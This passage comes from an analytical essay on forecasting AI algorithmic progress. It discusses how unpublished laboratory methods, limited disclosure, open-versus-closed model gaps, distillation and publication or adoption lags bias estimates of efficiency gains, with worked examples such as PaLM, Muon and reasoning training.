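A forecast will be too high if it counts the published gains of methods that laboratories have rejected. When the report on a new model doesn't mention a published technique, the laboratory may have found it useless, may never have tried it, or may be using it without saying so. AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), so they probably reject many methods, but outsiders see few of the results.

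Unreleased models make a forecast too low, because the forecaster starts from an outdated model. If a laboratory has privately trained a model with four times the effective compute of its public one, a forecaster who expects the next release to double effective compute will predict half of what the laboratory already has. The forecaster's estimate of the growth rate between releases can still be right if the delay before release stays about the same.

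Unpublished methods can bias a forecast in either direction, depending on which model the forecaster starts from.

### Counting a rediscovered method twice

Suppose a laboratory uses an unpublished method, with a compute-equivalent gain of 2, that skips training text the model has already learned. A university then publishes its own way of skipping such text, which also has a gain of 2 over the standard public recipe. The laboratory gains little or nothing by adding the university's method, because it already skips that text.

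The table holds training compute fixed and sets the effective compute of a model trained with the public recipe at 1, so the laboratory's current model has an effective compute of 2.

| Forecaster starts from | Forecast after adding the published method | Result if both methods fix the same weakness | Result if they fix different weaknesses and multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public recipe (1) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
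| The laboratory's current model (2) | 4 | 2 | 4 |

A forecaster who starts from the laboratory's model counts the same improvement twice, because the model's test scores already include the secret method's benefit. Starting from the public recipe gives the right answer when the methods do the same job, but misses half the total when they don't.

A forecaster who multiplies all the published gains overestimates more as the list of methods grows. If universities publish five methods that each have a gain of 2, and the laboratory already has equivalents of three, its next model gains a factor of 4 instead of 32. For a single method with a gain of 2, a forecaster who thinks there is a 50% chance that the laboratory already has an equivalent should expect an average gain of 1.5.

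Reasoning training is a real example of this overlap. DeepSeek published its training method for R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI had released its first reasoning model. Anyone who then multiplied their forecast for OpenAI's next model by 10, Epoch AI's central estimate of the gain from reasoning training, would have counted most of that gain twice. Forecasters could see the overlap because OpenAI had released a reasoning model, but a better data filter or learning-rate schedule leaves no visible sign.

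DeepSeek also developed MLA, which compresses the model's stored record of earlier text, and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same problem. Although both are public, an outsider can't tell whether a closed laboratory adopted them, rejected them or already had something equivalent.

### What the laboratories disclose

Developers of the leading closed models often don't reveal even how much compute they used. Epoch AI's table of models gives no training compute for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and marks its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative. It has firmer estimates for several open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, but none for some newer ones, such as Kimi K2.6. Without a figure for compute, a forecaster can't work out how much of a model's improvement came from scale and how much from methods, published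 or not.

Some laboratories also delay their papers. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers there often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," referring to the architecture that Google researchers introduced publicly in 2017.

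DeepMind blocked other papers altogether, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, which cites the same report. They included papers with sensitive information about Gemini and comparisons that made Gemini look worse than its competitors. Blocking papers with sensitive information hides methods that work, and blocking unfavorable comparisons can hide weaknesses, including ones that a published method might fix. These accounts come from researchers rather than a published policy, and they describe only one company.

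*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rates how much 13 companies disclose, using 100 indicators that include new ones on data and other topics. The average score fell from 58 in the 2024 edition to 40, according to aicatnews' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Part of that drop reflects a harder test, because the researchers added companies and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several indicators stricter.

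Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers seven companies that submitted their own reports, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, and six for which the researchers had to compile the information themselves: Anthropic, xAI, Mistral, Midjourney, DeepSeek and Alibaba. A company that submits a report doesn't necessarily reveal its methods. Forecasters have gotten more usable techniques from the papers of DeepSeek, which submitted no report, than from most companies' reports.

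Chinese developers of open-weight models still reveal more than their closed competitors, but not everything a forecaster needs. Anyone can download the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page and inspect its architecture. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot announced the model in October 2026 with a launch post instead of a technical report. According to the post, the model received substantially more reinforcement learning than its predecessor, on hundreds of kinds of task at once, and Moonshot reworked its training software so that extra compute would give stable returns. Maier infers that the two models share the same base and differ mainly in post-training. The downloadable files therefore show the part that hardly changed, and the post does not quantify the changes to post-training.

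Information about training data is even harder to find. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. If better data explains as much recent progress as Beren and Anson Ho suspect, even the open developers are withholding information about one of the most valuable improvements on the list.

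### A study of 809 models

Instead of asking what laboratories hide, a researcher can look for its effects. If a developer has better methods than everyone else, its models should score higher than other models trained with the same compute at the same time. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, applied this idea to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, adjusted for guessing, and fitted this equation:

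ln(score/(1 − score)) = constant + b × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. The period term is the same for all models released at about the same time, so it measures shared progress. The developer term is the same for all of a company's models. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

The fitted value of b is 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. Dividing any other term by b gives the number of tenfold increases in compute that would have the same effect. The term for the latest period is 0.69, so shared progress between the first period and the last reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.

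Across all 809 models, differences in compute explained 32 percent of the variation in scores. Developer effects and shared progress together explained about 21 percent, most of it from developers. The remaining 47 percent was specific to individual models. Among models from the major developers, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

Mertens and colleagues then compared the best model at the start of the period with the best at the end. They made the same comparison for the smallest model to score 15 percent. The table shows how much each source contributed to the change in log-odds.

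| Source | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Growth in compute accounts for more than all of the improvement in the best models. For small models, better methods made up for a 50-fold cut in compute, with shared and developer-specific advantages contributing about equally. Mertens and colleagues conclude that scale explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, and that a company's special methods mostly help it build smaller models.

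The conclusion about the frontier depends on doubtful compute figures. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4.5's size or training data, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP for its compute. That is eight times Epoch AI's speculative figure for Grok 4, a later model. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the compute they assumed, compute would contribute 2.1 instead of 2.9, and the unexplained penalty would shrink from −1.3 to −0.5.

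They repeated the analysis without such estimates, which made DeepSeek-V3 the best model, and compute still seemed to account for most of the improvement. But their training compute figure for DeepSeek-V3 is about 19 times the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in Epoch AI's table. It roughly matches the formula 6ND if N includes all 671 billion parameters of this mixture-of-experts model, although the model uses only 37 billion for each token. The improvement from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3 was about 1.8 in log-odds. With Epoch AI's figure and the same value of b, compute accounts for about 0.5 of that instead of 1.5, and most of the improvement comes from methods. This is only a rough check, because correcting the compute figures for every mixture-of-experts model would also change b.

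The same problem probably makes DeepSeek look less efficient than it is. Its estimated advantage over small developers is only 2.3-fold, compared with about 60-fold for Microsoft. The estimates for the closed laboratories are too uncertain to be much use. OpenAI's estimated advantage is about 10-fold, but the range within one standard error is 1.4-fold to 79-fold. The effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are all statistically indistinguishable from zero.

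Estimates of shared progress vary just as widely with the choice of models. The published coefficients imply a gain of about 51-fold among the larger models from major developers, 1.7-fold among the smaller ones, and 7.5-fold overall.

A developer's advantage also includes things other than its secrets, such as public methods that it applied unusually well and training on the outputs of a stronger model. Conversely, the equation counts an unpublished method as shared progress if several laboratories find it independently. The study also excludes reasoning models, so it can't measure what was probably the most valuable secret of 2024.

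### Why open models are only a few months behind

Open-weight models have not fallen far behind closed ones, as they should have if secret methods gave closed laboratories a large and lasting advantage. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the number of days from when a released closed model first matched an open model's score to when the open model's parameters became public. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. Customers could already use the Kimi model on October 24, so Moonshot was at most 53 days behind by this measure. By December 3 no open model had beaten Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the gap had grown to 93 days.

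Other measurements give longer gaps. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) used its own tests to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covered only cybersecurity.

| Measurement | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, best open model | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, average on its capabilities index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
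| Barry, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 months |

Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is significantly better. Requiring the open model to score higher would lengthen the average gap from four months to six. Familiar tests also make open models look better than they are, because their developers seem to train harder for those tests. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Some of that difference may come from companies that run open models for customers in ways that lower their performance. None of these measurements includes closed models that the laboratories haven't released.

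The gap may be short because secret methods matter little. After April 2024, the leading models gained about 1.8 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year, so a four-month lead equals about a fourfold difference in effective compute. A closed laboratory that trained its models with four times as much compute would have that lead without any secret methods. Closed laboratories can afford this, since Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

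The other explanation is that secret methods matter a great deal but their effects spread quickly. Open and closed developers would then also end up with about equally good methods, so the average gap doesn't distinguish the two explanations. The timing of the gap helps more, because a closed laboratory's new method wouldn't open a gap if secrets mattered little.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which open models catch up with closed ones and closed laboratories then move ahead again. In December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 nearly matched GPT-4o on the paper's combined score for older tests, 94.1 to 95.5. But OpenAI had already released a preview of o1 in September, and on tests of reasoning it remained 12 points ahead of the best open model even after DeepSeek-R1 appeared. An updated R1 closed that gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after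 the preview. Closed laboratories then moved ahead again with models that carry out long tasks. An open model took 4.8 months to match the first of these, Claude Opus 4.5.

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each generation. They base this on three generations and on tests they chose partly by personal judgment, so the trend may not continue. But o1 fits the second explanation well, because its advantage came mainly from a new training method that competitors reproduced within months.

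They could do so partly because OpenAI had shown it was possible. Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved soon after the first one did. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Competitors can even be more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of Epoch's speculative figure for o1.

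Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, for example from OpenAI to Mistral. But the large laboratories also hire from smaller ones and read their papers, so this exchange doesn't clearly favor open developers. Copying doesn't remove the need for experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs.

Distillation is the most direct way to benefit from a secret method without learning it. A developer has a stronger model write many answers and trains its own model on them, which transfers much of the method's benefit. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Ho tentatively estimates that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold. It works less well for very small models. On the AIME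 mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 percent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the catching up comes from distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a similar accusation against Moonshot. If the accusations are right, the gap is short partly because these companies had access to closed models, and it would widen if laboratories kept their best models to themselves.

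The short gap is therefore poor evidence that laboratories have few valuable secrets, but it does suggest that the benefits of a secret method usually reach other developers within a year. A forecaster predicting what open developers will achieve can start from today's best closed models without knowing how they work. For the next leading model, the forecaster must consider that its developer may already use an equivalent of each newly published method.

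## When a published advance reaches the leading models

Whether a laboratory already uses an equivalent of a new method depends partly on timing. A paper's date shows only when outsiders could first read about the method. Laboratories may have been using it in their leading models for months by then, or may not adopt it until years later.

### Five dates

An advance that ends up in a leading model has five dates:

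1. A laboratory first gets the method to work.
2. Someone publishes the method.
3. A developer uses it in a large training run.
4. The developer releases the resulting model.
5. The developer discloses that the model used the method.

The publication lag is the time from a method's first success to its publication, and the adoption lag is the time from publication to the method's use in a leading model.

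Suppose a laboratory gets a new optimizer to work in January, starts a large run with it in April, releases the model in October and publishes the optimizer in December. The publication lag is eleven months, and the adoption lag is minus eight months because the run started before the paper appeared. An outsider who reads the paper and allows a year for adoption will expect the gain the following December, 14 months after customers first received it. But a competitor that learns of the optimizer from the paper can't start adopting it until the paper appears. The adoption lag for a method can therefore differ between laboratories.

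Developers rarely make public a technique's first success or the start of the large run that uses it, and they may never disclose that they used it. Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, recorded which of 26 innovations the ten largest documented language models had adopted by June 2023. They left out GPT-4, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 because the developers hadn't said enough about their methods. They also dropped one technique, restarting a run from an earlier saved copy when the loss suddenly rises. Google reported doing this for PaLM, but Cottier and colleagues suspected that many other developers did it without saying so.

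### Eight cases

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, gives publication dates for 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. The table combines some of these dates with others from papers and model pages. For instance, the catalogue *Transformer models* (2023) lists the components of PaLM, which Google described in April 2022. The publication and release dates are documented, but the last column is inferred, since training must have begun before the release.

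| Method | Published | Large model known to have used it | Gap | Large run under way (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | 2017 | PanGu-Σ, 2023 | about 6 years | by early 2023 |
| Multi-query attention | 2019 | PaLM, April 2022 | 28 to 39 months | by early 2022 |
| SwiGLU activation | February 2020 | PaLM, April 2022 | 26 months | by early 2022 |
| Rotary position encoding | February 2021 | PaLM, April 2022 | 14 months | by early 2022 |
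| Chinchilla's scaling rule | March 2022 | Chinchilla, March 2022 | 0 | before March 2022 |
| Multi-token prediction | April 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 8 months | by late 2024 |
| Muon optimizer | 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 7 to 18 months | by mid-2025 |
| Reasoning by reinforcement learning | January 2025 | o1 preview, September 2024 | −4 months | before September 2024 |

Each gap runs from publication to release, so it overstates the adoption lag by at least the length of the training run. The error may be much larger if an earlier model used the method and its developer didn't disclose it. For example, PanGu-Σ seems to be the only mixture-of-experts model among the ten that Cottier and colleagues studied, but nobody outside OpenAI could check whether GPT-4 was one too.

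In two of the cases, developers used the method in a large model before anyone published it. Hoffmann and colleagues had already trained Chinchilla when they published their scaling rule. OpenAI released the o1 preview before DeepSeek published its recipe for the same kind of training.

The publication date can be ambiguous too. Barnett dates rotary encoding to February 2021 but cites a journal version from February 2024. Going by the journal date, PaLM would have used the method 22 months before it was published. Cottier and colleagues found several candidates for the first paper on normalizing before each layer, and the papers that used the idea credit different earlier work.

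A bigger ambiguity is which version of a method to date. A forecaster needs the date of the version that delivers the gain. DeepSeek's recipe for reasoning uses GRPO, which Skarupke considers only a modest improvement on PPO, a reinforcement-learning method from 2017. If PPO is the advance, it took seven years to produce a reasoning model. Likewise, mixture of experts goes back to 2017, but DeepSeek published its own version, with many small experts, in January 2024 and used it within the year.

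Barnett's dates also allow a rough check on a single model, DeepSeek-V3, for which the catalogue lists 17 innovations. Twelve came from elsewhere, and their median age was just over three years on the day the model's report appeared. The youngest, multi-token prediction, was eight months old. DeepSeek's own five had a median age of about six months.

Those ages can be longer than the adoption lags, because developers keep using old methods. Rotary encoding was almost four years old when DeepSeek-V3 used it, but PaLM had used it when it was 14 months old. Barnett also warns that developers tend to cite their own work. Even so, the difference between six months and three years is what we would expect if laboratories can adopt their own methods sooner than other people's.

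### What a lag does to the measured rate

If the best methods inside laboratories improve at a steady rate and each becomes public after the same delay, the public record is out of date but improves at the same rate. For example, if efficiency grows fourfold a year, a three-month delay leaves the public record behind by a factor of 4^(3/12), or 1.4, and a 15-month delay leaves it behind by a factor of 5.7.

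A lag that changes does distort the rate. Let τ be the time at which a laboratory invents a method and ℓ(τ) the lag before it becomes public. Outsiders see it at time

t = τ + ℓ(τ)

While inventions advance by a short time dτ, the public calendar advances by (1 + ℓ′) dτ, where ℓ′ is the rate at which the lag lengthens. The same progress is spread over a longer period, so

measured log rate = true log rate / (1 + ℓ′)

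The log rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If the lag grows from 3 to 15 months over two years, it lengthens by half a month per month, so ℓ′ is 0.5. Fourfold growth a year then looks like about 2.5-fold growth a year (4^(1/1.5)).

| Month of invention | Efficiency | Lag | Month it becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 months | 3 |
| 12 | 4 | 9 months | 21 |
| 24 | 16 | 15 months | 39 |

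Laboratories took 12 months to make each fourfold improvement, but outsiders saw one only every 18 months. If the lag had instead shrunk from 15 to 3 months, outsiders would have seen a fourfold improvement every 6 months, or 16-fold growth a year. Once the lag stops changing, the measured rate returns to the true one, although the public record remains further behind than before if the lag grew, or closer if it shrank.

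The effect is different when a laboratory that used to publish at once suddenly introduces a six-month embargo, like the one reported at Google DeepMind. The affected papers stop for six months and then resume at the old pace, so someone measuring progress from them over that one year would see a twofold improvement instead of a fourfold one.

A change in the lag matters less when the record is longer. Ho and colleagues estimated their halving time of 8.4 months from about eleven years of models. If the lag had grown by a full year over that period, the record would contain only ten years of inventions, and the true halving time would be about 7.6 months. That correction is much smaller than the uncertainty in their estimate. But the same change in lag could cause an estimate based on the past two years to miss half of the progress.

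No one seems to have measured how publication lags for training methods have changed. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) measures a related lag, the age of language models when studies comparing them appear. Across 1,845 publications, the median age rose from 246 days in 2023 to 557 in 2025, then fell slightly to 531 in 2026.

These lags are sorted by publication date rather than invention date, which changes the formula. The measured log rate of progress is now the true log rate times 1 − m′, where m′ is the number of days the lag grows per day of publication time. Between 2023 and 2025 the lag grew by 311 days in about 730, so m′ was 0.43. To someone who followed AI only through these studies, fourfold progress a year would have looked like about 2.2-fold.

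But part of the increase was unavoidable because few capable chat models existed before 2023, so a study published that year could hardly test an old one. The models' age also varied by type of publication. In 2024, the median was 504 days in journal articles and 226 in preprints, which researchers post without waiting for a journal. A forecaster who switches from journals to preprints will measure a shorter lag and may mistake the change for faster progress.

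### Why some methods wait for years

Some methods do little for the small models on which researchers first test them. One example is multi-query attention, which saves memory by having a model's parallel attention "heads" share one record of earlier text instead of each storing its own. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, researchers in 2019 tested it mainly on models small enough that memory wasn't a major concern. Its value became clear only as models grew, and PaLM, Falcon and StarCoder all used it.

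Other advances can be used now but need future hardware to deliver their full gain. Less precise numbers save memory, but they save time only on chips that can calculate with them quickly. Barnett dates an early study of 8-bit formats for neural networks to June 2022, two and a half years before DeepSeek-V3. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the next step, which stores the parameters of most experts as 4-bit numbers. Existing chips have the same peak speed when multiplying 4-bit by 8-bit numbers as when multiplying two 8-bit numbers, but future chips could in theory do the former a third more efficiently.

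A method may also fail at scale until someone fixes it. Hyper-connections replace the single stream of numbers that runs through a network's layers with several parallel streams, and the model learns how to mix them. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers, because repeated mixing can amplify the signal. DeepSeek-V4 uses a version in which the mixing table has no negative numbers and each row and column adds up to 1, so mixing can't amplify the signal, however many layers the network has.

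Muon also needed changes. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Muon* with speed records on small models. In February 2025, *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* noted that nobody had shown it to work on larger ones. The paper added weight decay and adjusted the size of each parameter's updates, then reported about twice the efficiency of AdamW and introduced a 16-billion-parameter model.

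Doubts remained about using Muon for much larger models. *Dion* (April 2025) estimated that Muon would in theory add only 0.5 percent to the computation for a training run the size of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3. But the existing software made many chips repeat the same work, and *Dion* reported no known working version that avoided this. Three months later, Moonshot released Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. According to NVIDIA's *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, new techniques resolved the instabilities that appeared while scaling up.

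DeepSeek took longer to adopt Muon. DeepSeek-V3 used AdamW, and the company switched to Muon with DeepSeek-V4 in 2026. Its engineers developed their own efficient way to divide Muon's work among chips for that model. A developer can't easily change a model's optimizer or architecture after pre-training is finished. If a laboratory starts a new base model once a year, a method that is ready a month too late for one model won't get into the next for another eleven months.

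Poor tuning can delay adoption because it makes evidence hard to trust. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examined a method that varies Muon's weight decay during training. On small models, about 90 percent of the reported advantage disappeared once the researchers tuned constant weight decay just as carefully. The remaining advantage was real and rose from 10 to 21 percent of the original figure as the models became eight times larger. A careful test on a small model could therefore have led a laboratory to reject the method.

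None of these explanations applies to SwiGLU. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, found that it lowered a small model's loss from 1.677 to 1.636 with the same number of parameters and operations. The change is simple to program and has no apparent computational drawback. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) confirmed the benefit, with loss falling from 1.865 to 1.806. Shazeer worked at Google and co-wrote the PaLM paper, so Google's engineers must have known about SwiGLU.

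One possible reason is that the gain was small and unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues later measured it at 1.17, and Shazeer could only attribute the success to "divine benevolence". A team about to spend millions on one run has good reason to keep the recipe it trusts. That reason disappears once the method has proved safe in a large model. DeepSeek kept multi-token prediction unchanged in V4 because it had already been validated in V3.

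### Why others take months

Reasoning training spread within months of o1's release. Since reinforcement learning starts from a finished base model, other laboratories didn't have to wait for their next pre-training run. The gain was also large enough to justify dropping other work. According to Skarupke, many methods turned out to work, so competitors didn't need to discover OpenAI's exact method.

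A change late in pre-training can be quick to adopt for a similar reason. Barnett lists Llama 3 as using an idea from a May 2024 paper, finishing pre-training on especially good data. Meta's report on Llama 3 appeared only two months after that paper, though Meta could have added this step to a run already under way. But Barnett counts a method if the developer cites it as an inspiration, so Meta may also have thought of it independently.

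Developers don't always wait for public proof before adopting a method, either. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on two mixture-of-experts models with 30 and 72 billion parameters, in runs of up to about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Muon did as well or better, and its advantage grew when each update used more text. The comparison appeared a year after Moonshot released Kimi K2, which was trained with Muon. A forecaster who waited for the comparison before including Muon would have been at least a year late for Moonshot's models.

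### Forecasting a range of arrival dates

The gaps in the eight cases run from minus four months to about six years, so an average would describe few of them. The gaps also seem to have shortened. The four methods published before 2022 took at least 14 months to appear in a large model, and the four published since then took at most 18 months.

Part of that trend is an artefact, because a method from 2024 can appear in the table only if a developer adopted it by the end of 2026. Any 2024 method with a four-year lag is still missing. Skarupke wrote in January 2026 that the big models weren't really using state-space models and linear attention, two cheaper replacements for ordinary attention. NVIDIA uses a state-space design called Mamba for some of the layers in its Nemotron model, but at 30 billion parameters that isn't a leading model. When leading models do adopt these methods, the lags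 will be long, and the average for recent years will rise.

Many published methods never reach the leading models. In the 2021 retest that confirmed SwiGLU, a redesign called the Evolved Transformer had a final loss of 1.890, worse than the plain Transformer's 1.865. A table of adopted methods leaves out such failures, so a forecast needs a separate probability that developers will never use a method.

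Suppose a paper reports a twofold gain, and a forecaster wants to know what it will add to a laboratory's next base model. The forecaster gives a 25 percent chance that the laboratory already uses an equivalent, a 35 percent chance that it will adopt the method in time, and a 40 percent chance that it will adopt it later or never. The expected gain is 0.35 × 2 + 0.65 × 1, or 1.35. By the base model after that, the chance that the laboratory has newly adopted the method might rise to 55 percent, and the expected gain to 1.55. The 25 percent chance of existing use adds nothing to either estimate, because the laboratory's current model would already include the benefit.

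The right date also depends on the question. Lifland and colleagues dated each technique by its release, which assumes no adoption lag. That suits their purpose fairly well, because they wanted to know what people could do with a published or stolen model, and anyone can try a new prompt the day it appears. The release date would be wrong for a new optimizer, which can't improve a model until someone trains one with it.

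Model release dates can mislead in the same way. Olmo 3's training took about eight weeks, so its developers had to settle the architecture at least that long before release. Testing adds to that delay, and larger models can take longer. Some releases involve no new pre-training. If Kimi K3.1 Pro shares its predecessor's base model, as Maier infers, no architecture or optimizer published between the two releases could have contributed to the improvement.

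PaLM shows how large the error can be when a forecaster assumes that new models follow the best published rule. It appeared in April 2022, within weeks of Hoffmann and colleagues' paper, which recommended about 20 tokens per parameter but came out too late to affect PaLM's training. Google had trained the model's 540 billion parameters on 780 billion tokens, or 1.4 per parameter. With the corrected constants, the best use of the same compute would have been about 155 billion parameters and 2.7 trillion tokens, for a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.7.
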